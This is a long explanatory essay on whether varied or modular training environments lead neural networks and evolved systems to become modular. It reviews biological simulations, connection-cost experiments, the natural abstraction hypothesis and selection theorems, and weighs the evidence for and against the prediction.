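# Will Modular Environments Make AI Systems Modular? The Selection Argument and Its Evidence

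## What the prediction says and where it came from

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts whose components interact much more with each other than with the rest of the system. Cars are modular, so a mechanic can change the spark plugs without touching the muffler. Animals are also modular, with different organs for breathing and digestion. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind present-day AI, may or may not be modular. This matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend, because an engineer can inspect a modular system one part at a time, but can't do so if everything in the system depends on everything else.

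Some alignment researchers predict that a system selected to perform well in a world of separable parts, on objectives that vary part by part, will itself come to consist of separable parts. They borrowed the reasoning from biology.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The training loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Developers of current AI systems lower it by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change to all the weights that reduces the loss fastest. The biologists' simulations instead used evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly score a population of networks and copy the better ones with random mutations. Neither method, in its plain form, rewards a network for being modular. If modules appear,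 something about the task or the search must have favoured them.

### Weights, functions and concepts

"Consists of separable parts" can mean three things. Structural modularity means that the network's units form groups, with many connections within each group and few between groups. Functional modularity means that disabling one part (ablation) destroys one ability and spares the rest. The third and most ambitious meaning is that the parts match concepts a person would recognise. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who did most to bring the idea into AI with his post *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), holds this third view. In a later review of the post, he wrote that trained deep learning systems probably have "modular, human-interpretable internal structure", at least for humans who know the environment that shaped them.

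A toy network shows how much these claims can differ. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and two outputs, and it must copy each input to its own output. In one solution, the first hidden unit carries x₁ and the second carries x₂, with no connections between the two paths. In another, the first hidden unit holds x₁ + x₂ and the second holds x₁ − x₂, so half their sum gives x₁ and half their difference gives x₂. Both networks produce the same outputs for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them, but in the second network every hidden unit connects to both inputs and both outputs.

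Ablation gives a less obvious result. Disable either hidden unit of the tangled network and both outputs go wrong, which looks like a lack of functional modularity. But suppose an investigator removes the *sum* of the two hidden units and leaves their difference alone. Then only the first output fails. The functions do separate, along combinations of units, so the verdict depends on what the investigator will accept as a part. (Large networks make this harder still by storing more features than they have units, which is known as superposition.)

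Even if a network had clean modules, each with one job, those jobs might not match any human concept. Predicting that the modules will be readable requires the further assumption that the network's categories match those of its human readers.

### The Q score

Most of the early evidence concerns structure, and the usual yardstick is a number from the study of networks, the Q score. Take a network with L links and some proposed division of its nodes into modules. For each module s, count the links that lie wholly inside it, ℓₛ, and the link-ends attached to its nodes, dₛ. Then

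Q = Σₛ [ ℓₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the module. The second is the share one would expect to fall there if someone cut every link in half and rejoined the ends at random.

Suppose a network has six nodes in two triangles, with one link joining the triangles, for seven links in total. Each triangle contains three of the links, and its nodes have 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 of the 14 link-ends. If the triangles are the modules, each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 5/28, so Q is 5/14, or about 0.36. If the two nodes that join the triangles form one module and the remaining pairs form two more, Q drops to 0.08. If all six nodes are in one module, Q is zero. Removing the link between the triangles raises Q to 0.5, the maximum for two modules. The maximum for n modules is 1 − 1/n, which requires them to be equal and fully disconnected.

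A network's Q is the score of the best division that a search can find. Of the two copying networks above, the pair of threads scores 0.5, while no division of the tangled version scores above zero. Q therefore distinguishes such networks, at least when they differ in which links exist.

A search through many possible divisions of a network will find one with a high Q by chance, even if the network is random, and particularly if it is sparse. Some researchers therefore rescale the score as Qm = (Q − Qrand)/(Qmax − Qrand), where Qrand is the average Q for randomised networks and Qmax is the highest Q a comparable network could reach. Values of Qm and plain Q are not directly comparable. Q in this form also counts links but ignores what passes along them, so two connections whose effects always cancel still count as two.

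### Goals that change piece by piece

Biologists were puzzled that protein networks, cells and bodies are plainly modular, while simulated evolution, which should imitate the process that made them, produced non-modular networks. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) reports that, usually, when the goal stays constant, even a network that starts out modular soon evolves connections that raise its fitness but reduce its modularity.

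In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed a way for modularity to evolve. Every 20 generations, they switched the goal to a different one built from the same subtasks, a method called modularly varying goals (MVG). For example, a logic circuit with four inputs might first have to compute "exactly one of x and y is on, AND exactly one of z and w is on". The next goal keeps both halves but replaces the AND with an OR. Sharing the subtasks is essential because evolution can't build on earlier progress if successive goals are unrelated.

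Their other test used tiny neural networks and an artificial retina, a grid four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns on the left half count as a left object (L), and certain patterns on the right half as a right object (R). Under the fixed goal "L and R", the evolved networks were non-modular. When the goal alternated between "L and R" and "L or R", Kashtan and Alon reported networks with one module for each side of the retina and a small final stage that combined the modules' outputs. Only that final stage had to change when the goal switched. The logic circuits were also non-modular under a fixed goal and modular under varying ones. Wentworth notes in his summary that circuits reached a given level of performance much sooner under varying goals, although they had to change their behaviour every 20 generations.

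In the proposed mechanism, a network with separate parts for the two subtasks needs only a mutation or two near its output when the AND becomes an OR. A tangled network may need changes in many places, which random mutation rarely produces together. Over many switches, lineages that can adapt with fewer mutations outcompete the rest. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later replaced the simulations with a model simple enough to solve by hand, and suggested a mechanism for both the quick appearance of modules and the speed-up.

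The neural-network half of the 2005 result is less secure than its fame suggests, because a 2022 attempt to replicate it produced non-modular networks under both regimes. The evidence from living things is also thin. Parter and colleagues reported that bacterial species from more variable habitats have more modular metabolic networks, as one would expect from MVG. But this is a correlation between species, and *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) later reexamined it.

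A related theory explains how modularity could evolve even when goals stay fixed. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) studied gene networks in which one genotype has to produce different patterns of activity under different conditions, as when one genome builds several kinds of tissue. Modules help such a network gain a new pattern without disrupting the old ones. Under MVG, the genes have to change after each switch of goal, whereas here the same genes serve every condition. An AI model that uses one fixed set of weights for many kinds of request seems closer to this second case.

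### Connection costs as a rival explanation

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, doubted that changing environments could explain so much modularity, because nobody knew how many natural environments change in a modular way, or whether they do so often enough. They proposed instead that selection favours fewer and shorter connections, since nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. This selection would produce modules as a by-product, even in an environment that never changes.

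They tested this on the same eight-pixel retina with the goal fixed at "L and R". Each network had at most 8, 4 and 2 units in its three hidden layers, and its performance was the percentage of correct answers over all 256 possible patterns. In one condition, selection depended only on performance. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, the summed squared length of all links, but this second criterion applied only a quarter of the time. Populations of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs per condition. To measure adaptation, the team took networks with perfect scores and switched them to the other goal.

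| Outcome in Clune and colleagues' retina experiments | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a pair of nodes that solve the two halves exactly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
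| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues also mapped the best network they could find at each combination of cost and modularity. Networks with perfect performance appeared across the whole map, including where modularity was low. This largely explains why selection for performance alone does not produce modules, since a non-modular network can already perform perfectly. The lowest-cost perfect networks, however, were modular.

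Part of the rise in Q has nothing to do with the structure of the task. Networks under a connection cost have fewer links, and the same paper found that networks with low connection costs tend to have higher Q even when they are random and useless. Q also rose, though by less, on a task with no separable halves, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were on. The counts of functional separation are harder to explain away, because no run without the cost achieved it. Making mutations that remove links ten times as common as mutations that add them, instead of imposing a cost, made the networks neither sparser nor modular.

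The same counts show that the success was only partial. The retina task divides neatly into two halves that a person would name at once, yet only 39 per cent of the runs with a connection cost produced nodes that computed exactly those halves. Even in a network of 23 nodes, structure, function and recognisable concept did not always coincide.

Networks evolved with a connection cost adapted in 3 generations rather than 65, but modularity may explain only part of the difference. The connection cost still applied after the goal switched, and these networks also had fewer parameters to adjust.

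Clune and colleagues did not refute MVG. In their simulations, varying goals at the best switching rate, with no connection cost, produced about as much modularity as the cost did in a constant environment, and combining the two produced more than either alone. The cost had the advantage of still working when the environment changed slowly. In press materials for *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity* (2013), Clune says that "Without a cost, modules never form", which is true of the constant environment but too strong as a general statement. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up from his group, strengthened the case for costs by testing networks on a task with a hierarchical structure. The networks became hierarchical only when connections had a cost, and they then became modular too.

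If varied goals produce modules, a sufficiently varied training environment might be enough to make an AI system modular. If pressure to limit wiring produces them, the outcome depends on whether training penalizes connections, and a developer might have to add that penalty deliberately. Even then, the biological result may not carry over to AI. Clune and colleagues mention an earlier study in which networks that learned, instead of evolving, became more modular under pressure for short connections, but they add that the finding failed to replicate with other learning algorithms.

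### From biology to AI

In his 2019 post, Wentworth interprets one chapter of Alon's textbook, *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, and summarizes the MVG experiments in a general rule that "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment". The rule predicts that systems will be modular where requirements vary independently of each other and non-modular where requirements stay fixed.

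His examples come from Alon's book. Bacteria steer towards some chemicals and away from others (chemotaxis). Different species need to follow different chemicals, with different trade-offs between speed and energy, and the machinery has separate components for sensing, processing and motion. Animals have to breathe, eat, move and reproduce, and a new habitat may change the food without changing the air, so the lungs and digestive tract are separate organs. The ribosome, the structure in a cell that assembles proteins, is the contrasting case. Its task hardly varies, and most of its pieces have no obvious distinct function.

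The ribosome is the most useful of these cases because a theory that predicted modules everywhere would get it wrong. Still, one of the theory's inventors chose these few cases for a textbook, and Wentworth admitted that he had seen no quantitative evidence for how well MVG describes real evolution.

When a reader raised connection costs in the comments, Wentworth gave two reasons for doubting that they are the main cause of modularity. First, if they mattered that much, organisms should spend a large part of their resources on connections, and apart from the human brain most do not seem to. Signalling molecules in a bacterium, for example, take few resources to make. Second, he thought the mechanism too delicate to explain modularity across nearly all of life, because cost and benefit must balance closely or one will swamp the other. The simulations partly answer this second point, since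 Clune and colleagues got similar results when the cost criterion applied all the time instead of a quarter of the time. But their algorithm keeps a whole range of trade-offs between performance and cost in the population, so nobody has to pick the right balance. Ordinary AI training minimises a single loss, so a developer who adds a connection cost must choose its weight, and Wentworth's worry about balance applies again.

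Until then the claim had been about organisms, and its extension to machine learning was only implied. Wentworth turned that extension into a research programme with his 2021 post *Selection Theorems*. He defines a selection theorem, roughly, as a result about which kinds of agent will be selected for in some broad class of environments. The selection can come from natural selection, AI training or the profit motive, and he hopes for results that cover all of them. An agent's "kind", or type signature, is his term for what its high-level components are, how they connect to each other and to the world, and how they relate to the physical or computational stuff that implements them.

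He counts some older results as selection theorems already. Coherence theorems, for instance, are about an agent that accepts or refuses bets. If no other strategy does at least as well as the agent's in every outcome and better in some, the agent behaves as if it had a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) and maximised its expected value. The theorem describes only the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether anything inside the agent corresponds to the utility function, just as the copying network's perfect outputs didn't show whether it consisted of two threads or a tangle.

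That gap is the one Wentworth (2021) most wanted to close in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*. He asked whether evolved agents have separate modules for their goals, their model of the world and the search process that turns the two into action. He guessed that they do, if they are large and evolve in sufficiently complex environments. His question extended the discussion of modularity from organs to whether an AI system's goals have a particular location within it and, if so, where.

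The guess assumes that the environment is modular, which Wentworth derives from another of his conjectures, the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, short summaries of parts of the world can keep most of the information relevant to distant parts, and many different kinds of mind will settle on the same summaries. If this is true, it also gives a reason to expect that people could understand the modules. In 2021, Wentworth knew of simulations in which varying goals produced modular networks, but he knew of no general theorem.

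## The argument from a modular world to a modular agent, step by step

Without a general theorem, the prediction rests on an informal argument with six premises.

1. The world has parts that change independently of each other.
2. Training exposes the learner to those changes.
3. A modular design can adapt to such a change by altering fewer parameters (a network's weights and other adjustable numbers) than a tangled design.
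4. Optimisers, the procedures that search for good parameters, therefore favour modular designs.
5. The modular design survives to the end of training.
6. The modules match concepts that people use.

Wentworth uses the natural abstraction hypothesis to defend the claims about the world's parts and about human concepts. Kashtan and Alon built the exposure to change into their simulations. AI developers can't assume that exposure, because nobody deliberately switches goals while a language model learns to predict text, and the text itself may or may not supply enough variation.

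The team that tried to replicate the retina experiment in 2022 made the argument about fewer parameter changes. Most of the support for the step from easier adaptation to selection is biological. Draghi and Wagner (2008), for example, studied populations whose members differ in evolvability, the capacity to produce offspring fitter than themselves. They found that mutants with lower evolvability were much less likely to take over a highly evolvable population, and that non-random changes in the environment could select for a modular pattern of variation. Finally, the modules have to survive until the end of training, because an auditor examines the finished model.

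### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An engineer can predict how the rest of a gearbox will move from one gear's angle of rotation, without tracking the gear's atoms. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth proposes that most of the physical world can be summarized this way. He divides the hypothesis into abstractability (a short summary of a system contains everything about it that matters far away), convergence (many kinds of mind learn the same summaries) and human-compatibility (those summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language).

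The main reason to expect abstractability is that chaos makes details unpredictable. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can predict where any ball will be. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so a distant observer can still use those. Wentworth also points to scientific experiments. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets consistent results.

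The summaries would be the interfaces between the world's parts. If a gear affects the rest of the machine only through its angle, its internal details can change without affecting the rest. But the first premise requires parts that vary separately as well as having good summaries, and the natural abstraction hypothesis supplies only the summaries. In a gearbox, for example, each gear has a one-number summary, but no gear can turn without turning its neighbours.

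In 2021, Wentworth wrote that the field lacked even the tools to test the hypothesis. The most developed piece of theory since then is a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. It concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the relation between the two with a latent variable, something inferred and not directly observed, such as the temperature of a gas. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable, Λ, can be worked out from Bob's, whichever one he uses. She has this guarantee exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

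Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that an observer who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₁ from X₂, or about X₂ from X₁. H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, so redundancy means that either observable alone determines Λ. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. Anyone can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and the detailed states of two distant chunks are unrelated apart from the shared temperature.

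Bob's variable must also mediate between X₁ and X₂, so it contains all the information they share. Alice's variable can be computed from either observable alone, so it consists of shared information, and Bob's variable therefore determines it. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ itself as his variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂. Alice's guarantee must hold in that case too, so Λ must be computable from X₁ alone and, by the same reasoning, from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

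The theorem allows for small errors. For example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. If each batch were a single flip, however, no variable would meet both conditions, because the two flips would be related through the bias but neither would reveal it.

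Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent, and they acknowledge that one does not always exist. How often natural latents occur in the real world is an empirical question. They also make the important assumption that the agents agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Suppose two particles are always close together, either both on the left or both on the right. If the observables are the two positions, either one is enough to tell which side the particles are on. An equally valid description uses the particles' midpoint and the distance between them, but the distance gives no information about the side, so the redundancy is lost.

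Even a guaranteed translation may be useless in practice, because the theorem doesn't rule out one that resembles the functions used in cryptography, which lose no information but can't feasibly be reversed. Wentworth and Lorell also didn't prove that trained systems use natural latents. They expect this of systems that must pass their predictions through a narrow channel, since a natural latent is the smallest variable that suffices. A conditional theorem now supports the convergence claim, while abstractability rests mainly on examples. Few people are working on either claim. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

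### Do networks use human concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell think there is ample practical evidence for convergence. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already had the concept. Researchers find many human-interpretable features inside neural networks. And in 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that independently trained networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis.

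The more recent *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) makes this evidence harder to interpret. It found that language models are similar mainly in how they represent their inputs, not in the later processing that leads to an answer. The similarity was also strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning fails. On a scale where 1 means that two networks' activations match apart from rotation and overall size, networks with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612. The random networks had learned nothing, so a substantial part of the similarity must come from the shared architecture.

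*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 58 models across three types of data and finds that the models converge towards language. It concludes that they are approaching the structure that language imposes on experience, rather than a neutral structure of the world. The LessWrong essay *An Ontology of Representations* similarly objects that current systems learn from photographs, text and code that people made, so their agreement may only reflect how humans and their instruments record the world.

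These objections weaken the hypothesis as a claim about all possible minds more than they weaken the premise about human concepts. An auditor mostly wants to know whether a model trained on human data has human concepts, and a drift towards language would make that more likely. The difference between models' reasoning is more worrying, because the modules are supposed to be parts of the processing. If two models represent a question similarly but answer it through different internal processes, the vocabulary that describes one model's parts may not fit the other's.

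### What counts as a modular change

In the biologists' experiments, it was obvious that "L and R" and "L or R" share two subtasks. The 2022 team wanted a definition that didn't depend on someone noticing the shared subtasks. They first reasoned that if people can think about a task in separate parts, some network must be able to as well, because a brain is a network. But a task might have a modular solution that no human has noticed, so they defined modular change by whether a modular solution exists.

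Switching between two losses, L1 and L2, is a modular change if some network N1 does well on L1, some network N2 does well on L2, and the two networks have identical parameters except inside one submodule. In the retina task, N1 and N2 would share the detectors for left and right objects and differ only in the final stage that combines their outputs. "Doing well" provisionally means reaching the lowest possible loss. If the networks differ in several submodules, those count together as one. The team expected to eventually replace this yes-or-no definition with one that allows for degrees.

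The definition only requires N1 and N2 to exist among the possible parameter settings. Training might never reach them, so the team needed a further argument for why an optimiser would select them over other settings.

### Counting dimensions

Suppose a modular network has 1,000 parameters, and when the loss switches from L1 to L2, at most the 100 parameters in one submodule have to change. A typical tangled network of the same size may need changes to almost all its parameters. If the optimiser can leave the modular network's other 900 parameters alone, it has a tenth as many dimensions to search.

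The time this saves depends on how the optimiser's search time grows with the number of dimensions, D.

| Search method | How search time grows | Gain from searching 100 dimensions instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every combination of ten values per parameter | 10ᴰ | 10⁹⁰⁰-fold |
| Gradient descent near a minimum, high estimate | D | 10-fold |
| Gradient descent near a minimum, low estimate | √D | About 3-fold |
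| Newton's method in a perfect bowl, counted in steps | Constant | None |

Near a minimum, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl in many dimensions. Gradient descent is slow when the bowl is steep in some directions and almost flat in others, and the time it needs depends on the ratio of the greatest curvature to the smallest. The 2022 team guessed, without much confidence, that for a typical network this ratio grows somewhere between √D and D. They expected a much larger gain from modularity far from the minimum, where the optimiser can get stuck. Newton's method uses the curvature to reach the bottom of a perfect bowl in one step, however many dimensions there are, though that step takes more computation. A module that greatly speeds up gradient descent could therefore make no difference to the number of steps Newton's method needs.

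The calculation also assumes that the optimiser changes the right 100 parameters. Gradient descent adjusts all 1,000 at once, using a single overall error. When "and" becomes "or", it generally changes the two detectors as well, although both were already perfect. Random mutation doesn't target the right module either, so only one mutation in ten would hit it.

Even if modular networks adapt faster, this is a weaker reason to expect them from AI training than from evolution. In an evolving population, designs that adapt quickly leave more copies. Ordinary gradient descent trains one network to lower its current loss, whatever the next switch will require. Any preference for modules has to arise indirectly, perhaps because each switch moves the network away from solutions that would need large changes.

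The definition also has a flaw, because large networks often have many more parameters than a task requires. Suppose any 100 of the 1,000 parameters are enough to solve either of two unrelated tasks. N1 can use 100 parameters for the first task and N2 can use the same 100 for the second, while the other 900 are unused and have identical values in both networks. The networks then differ only within that group of 100. If the group counts as a submodule, the change counts as modular, and almost any pair of losses would pass the test.

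The 2022 team accepted this criticism when a reader raised it. A better definition would have to require that the shared parameters be useful in both networks, which would mean measuring how much each part contributes. The team hoped to base this measure on the information that parts have in common, but two parts that never communicate can have a lot of information in common because each retains enough to reconstruct the same input.

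### Tangled networks tuned to a single switch

A typical tangled network may need hundreds of changes when the goal switches, but an unusual one may need only three, because a few of its weights can happen to control whether it computes "and" or "or". If the goal alternates between the same two options for thousands of generations, selection has plenty of time to find such a network, which will beat a modular one that needs more changes.

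The 2022 team arrived at this explanation after their networks stayed tangled under alternating goals. It would also explain why Clune and colleagues' modular networks adapted so much faster, since with only one switch, tangled networks had no chance to specialize in switching. On this view, modular networks cope better with new changes, but a tangled network can be fine-tuned to do better on a change that recurs many times. The team had not ruled out the simpler explanation that their evolutionary algorithm could not find modular solutions at all.

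Their remedy was randomly sampled modularly varying goals (RMVG). The goals still share the same subtasks, but there are so many that the learner never sees the same goal twice, or sees repeats too rarely to benefit from tuning itself to them. A non-modular solution would therefore gain nothing from a shortcut between two particular goals, while separate parts for the shared subtasks would be useful for every goal.

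The retina is too small to provide many such goals. With two subtasks, each answering yes or no, there are only 16 possible rules for combining the answers, and some of those ignore one or both sides. Three subtasks allow 256 rules and four allow 65,536, so each added subtask greatly increases the number of possible new goals.

Under RMVG, an optimiser constantly faces new goals and may never find a good solution to any of them. RMVG also makes the premise about exposure more demanding. Alternating between a few familiar tasks would not be enough, because the learner would have to keep encountering familiar subtasks in new combinations.

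### Altenberg's objection

Biologists often explain that modularity is valuable because it limits what a mutation disturbs. Wagner and Altenberg (1996) give the example of the fruit-fly gene *eyeless*. Altering its expression can change how the eye relates to the rest of the body while keeping the relations among the eye's parts intact, so a mutation can affect the eye as a unit without spoiling anything else.

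Altenberg, one of the two, later qualified this idea. In *Modularity in Evolution*, Altenberg (2005) argues that the benefits attributed to modularity come from a match between the ways an organism can vary and the directions selection favors, rather than from modularity itself. Modularity may make this match easier to achieve, but it doesn't guarantee it.

The two copying networks from earlier, one with separate threads and one that tangles the inputs into a sum and a difference, illustrate this. Suppose the new task is to double the first output and leave the second alone. Counting only the weights that lead into the outputs, the threaded network has to change one weight and the tangled network two. If the task is instead to double the part that the two outputs have in common and leave their difference alone, the tangled network again changes two weights, the ones that carry the sum. The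 threaded network has to change all four possible weights, two of which were zero, and so loses its separate threads.

So a modular network has the advantage only if changes in the environment line up with the divisions between the network's modules. The prediction partly allows for this, since it says that a system's modules will match those of its environment. But Altenberg's point makes the argument depend more on its first premise. Without evidence about which changes occur during training, knowing that the world has parts gives no reason to prefer one division of a network over another, or over no division.

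His objection also affects how we interpret experiments. If a population in a changing environment becomes more modular, selection may have favoured something else that happens to raise the modularity score. Gardner and Zuidema (2003), in *Is Evolvability Involved in the Origin of Modular Variation?*, made this criticism of an earlier simulation in which modularity had seemed to arise because it helped the system adapt to fluctuations. Using mathematical analysis and simulation, they showed that selection acted directly on the quantity the researchers had used as a sign of modularity, so a rise in that quantity couldn't show that selection favoured modularity itself.

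### Good modular solutions that search does not find

Even if a modular solution exists and is better than the alternatives, the optimiser still has to reach it. In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (2016), the biologist Colin Tosh tested this step in isolation, using a fixed goal. He started from an earlier study in which he and a colleague had compared networks with fixed wiring, so that only the weights evolved. In the modular networks, each module processed a different part of the input, and the results were combined at the end. The modular design did worse than one of the two non-modular designs in networks of 25 nodes, but significantly better than both in networks of 145 nodes.

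Tosh then let the wiring of the larger network evolve too. It had 96 inputs, 48 hidden units and one output, and had to respond to 100 randomly chosen input patterns while ignoring 156 others. In each generation, the best 10 of 50 networks produced five mutated copies each, and each possible connection between the inputs and the hidden units had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching on or off. After 10,000 generations, the networks had about 2,306 of these 4,608 possible connections. They were no more modular than controls with randomly rearranged connections, and they performed considerably worse than the networks with fixed wiring.

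Tosh changed the mutation rates and the task, enlarged the network, began with no connections between the inputs and hidden units, and made lost connections impossible to regain. None of these runs produced modules. He concluded that evolution by small steps kept ending in non-modular local attractors, regions of the search space that the population could not leave even though better solutions existed elsewhere. He cautioned that he had not tried every possible set-up or mapped the region around the end points.

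Modules did work when they were added in one large step. In a separate simulation, Tosh evolved a small network for 1,000 generations, duplicated it along with its weights, gave the copy a new stream of inputs and repeated the process until there were 16 modules. Performance dropped after each duplication, for longer in larger networks, but then generally rose above its previous level. Gradient descent also takes small steps, so an AI system might face a similar barrier, although gradient descent moves all the weights in a direction calculated to reduce error, while Tosh's mutations were random.

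Tosh's simulations kept the goal fixed, so the result is weaker evidence against varying goals than it may seem. Kashtan and colleagues had suggested that modularly varying goals help because each switch can push a population away from a local optimum. Some of the evolved networks' shortfall may also reflect the difficulty of evolving weights and wiring together, since the networks with fixed wiring that outperformed them included non-modular designs. The simulations show that a better modular solution isn't sufficient by itself, but they did not test whether switching goals would have helped.

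If switching between goals produces the modules, they may disappear when the switching stops, since Parter and colleagues reported that a constant goal usually erodes modularity. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review of this research, describes a model in which networks became highly optimised but not modular unless the simulation included extinctions, which suggests that some continuing disruption may be needed. Modules could still persist without such disruption if modular solutions occupy broad regions of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights do little harm. Otherwise, an AI system that acquired modules from varied training could lose them during a long final stage of training on one narrow objective.

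## What selection theorems have proved about modularity

Wentworth wanted theorems about the internal structure of selected agents, but for modularity he could cite only simulations. Nayebi (2026) continued his programme in *What Capable Agents Must Know* and proved a series of selection theorems. One proves that if an agent does well on several separate groups of tasks, its memory has a property Nayebi calls informational modularity. The theorem applies to agents of any architecture, including language models and animals, so it can't distinguish a divided architecture from an undivided one.

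### Bets on future observations

Nayebi's agent sees only part of its world. Its history, h, is everything it has observed and done so far. An examiner gives the agent what Nayebi calls a test, which combines a sequence of actions with a possible result, such as "go through the left-hand door, and there will be a red light on the other side". The agent bets for or against the result. The actions are then carried out, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly.

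Let p be the probability of the result, given the history. The margin, m, is the distance between p and ½, so a coin flip has a margin of zero. Regret is the share of the best achievable success rate that the agent gives up. If the agent takes the worse side of the bet with probability w, then

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose a result has a 75 per cent chance of occurring, which gives a margin of 0.25. An agent that always bets against it succeeds 25 per cent of the time instead of the achievable 75 per cent. It loses two thirds of the achievable success, so its regret is 2/3. If it bets against the result only one time in ten, its regret is about 0.07.

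Mistakes on near coin flips add almost no regret, so an agent can make them and still have low regret. Nayebi therefore chooses a threshold, γ (gamma), and draws conclusions only from tests with at least that margin. Always taking the worse side of such a test gives a regret of at least c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The tests must also include enough clear-cut bets of both kinds, because if "for" were almost always right, an agent could do well by always betting "for", without predicting anything.

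### What the agent has to remember

Nayebi represents the agent's memory as M = f(h), a function of the history h, and the agent's bets can depend on the history only through M. If f gives two histories the same value, the agent can't tell them apart and bets identically after both.

Suppose a robot faces a blank wall after one of two histories: it passed either a red light or a green one. A certain result has a 75 per cent chance after red and a 25 per cent chance after green. If the robot's memory merges the two histories, it bets on the result with the same probability, q, in both. It then makes the worse bet with probability 1 − q after red and q after green, which average to one half for any q. Its average regret over the two histories is therefore at least c(0.25)/2, or one third.

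The memory theorem generalises this example. Draw a random pair of histories that end in the same observation, and draw a random test. The weight of wrongly merged histories is the probability that the memory merges the pair even though the test has opposite clear-cut answers for the two. The theorem states that

average regret ≥ weight of wrongly merged histories × c(γ)/2

An agent with low regret therefore rarely merges histories that call for opposite bets.

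The result on modularity is a corollary. Sort the tests into blocks, and let pᵢ be the probability that a random test comes from block i. Then, for every block,

weight of wrongly merged histories in block i ≤ 2 × regret / (pᵢ × c(γ))

This follows because the overall regret is a weighted average of the blocks' regrets. A block that makes up a tenth of the tests can have at most ten times the overall regret.

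With γ = 0.25 and an overall regret of 0.01, the bound is 0.3 for a block that makes up a tenth of the tests. For a block that makes up a hundredth, the bound is 3, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. Clearer bets don't help enough, since the bound for the rare block only falls toward 2 as γ approaches its maximum of ½ and c(γ) approaches 1. An agent could fail completely on a hundredth of its tests and still have an average regret of 0.01.

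This matters for a system with many abilities. With a thousand equally common blocks and γ = 0.25, for example, overall regret must fall below about 0.0003 before the corollary rules anything out. The guarantee is weakest for rare abilities, which may be the ones an auditor cares about most.

### One undivided memory is enough

An agent that stores its entire history in one undifferentiated record, so that M(h) = h, satisfies the corollary perfectly. Its memory never merges any histories, so the weight of wrongly merged ones is zero in every block. The corollary requires the agent to keep the information that each block needs, but it doesn't require a separate part for each block, separate weights or a narrow interface between parts.

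The proof applies the memory theorem to each block in turn. It doesn't require the blocks to depend on different facts about the world or to vary independently of each other, so the corollary would still hold if an examiner sorted the tests into blocks alphabetically.

Nayebi also has a theorem about memories that don't store everything, which one might expect to be modular. It applies to agents whose regret approaches zero and whose memories keep only the distinctions that matter for clear-cut bets. If the tests cover all those distinctions, any two such memories are equivalent up to an invertible recoding, meaning each can be translated into the other without loss.

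But recoding a memory can mix parts that were separate. Suppose one block of tests depends on a yes-or-no fact A and another on a yes-or-no fact B. The smallest sufficient memory has four states. It can use one unit for A and another for B, or one unit for A and another for whether A and B agree. In the second case, recovering B takes both units. The two memories contain the same information and support the same bets, but only the first has a separate part for each block. The copying network that stored a sum and a difference worked like the second memory.

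The recoding theorem better supports the claim that different minds learn the same summaries. Two agents that face the same tests and meet the theorem's conditions must draw the same distinctions between histories. As with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents, however, a translation between the agents' summaries exists but may be hard to find or use.

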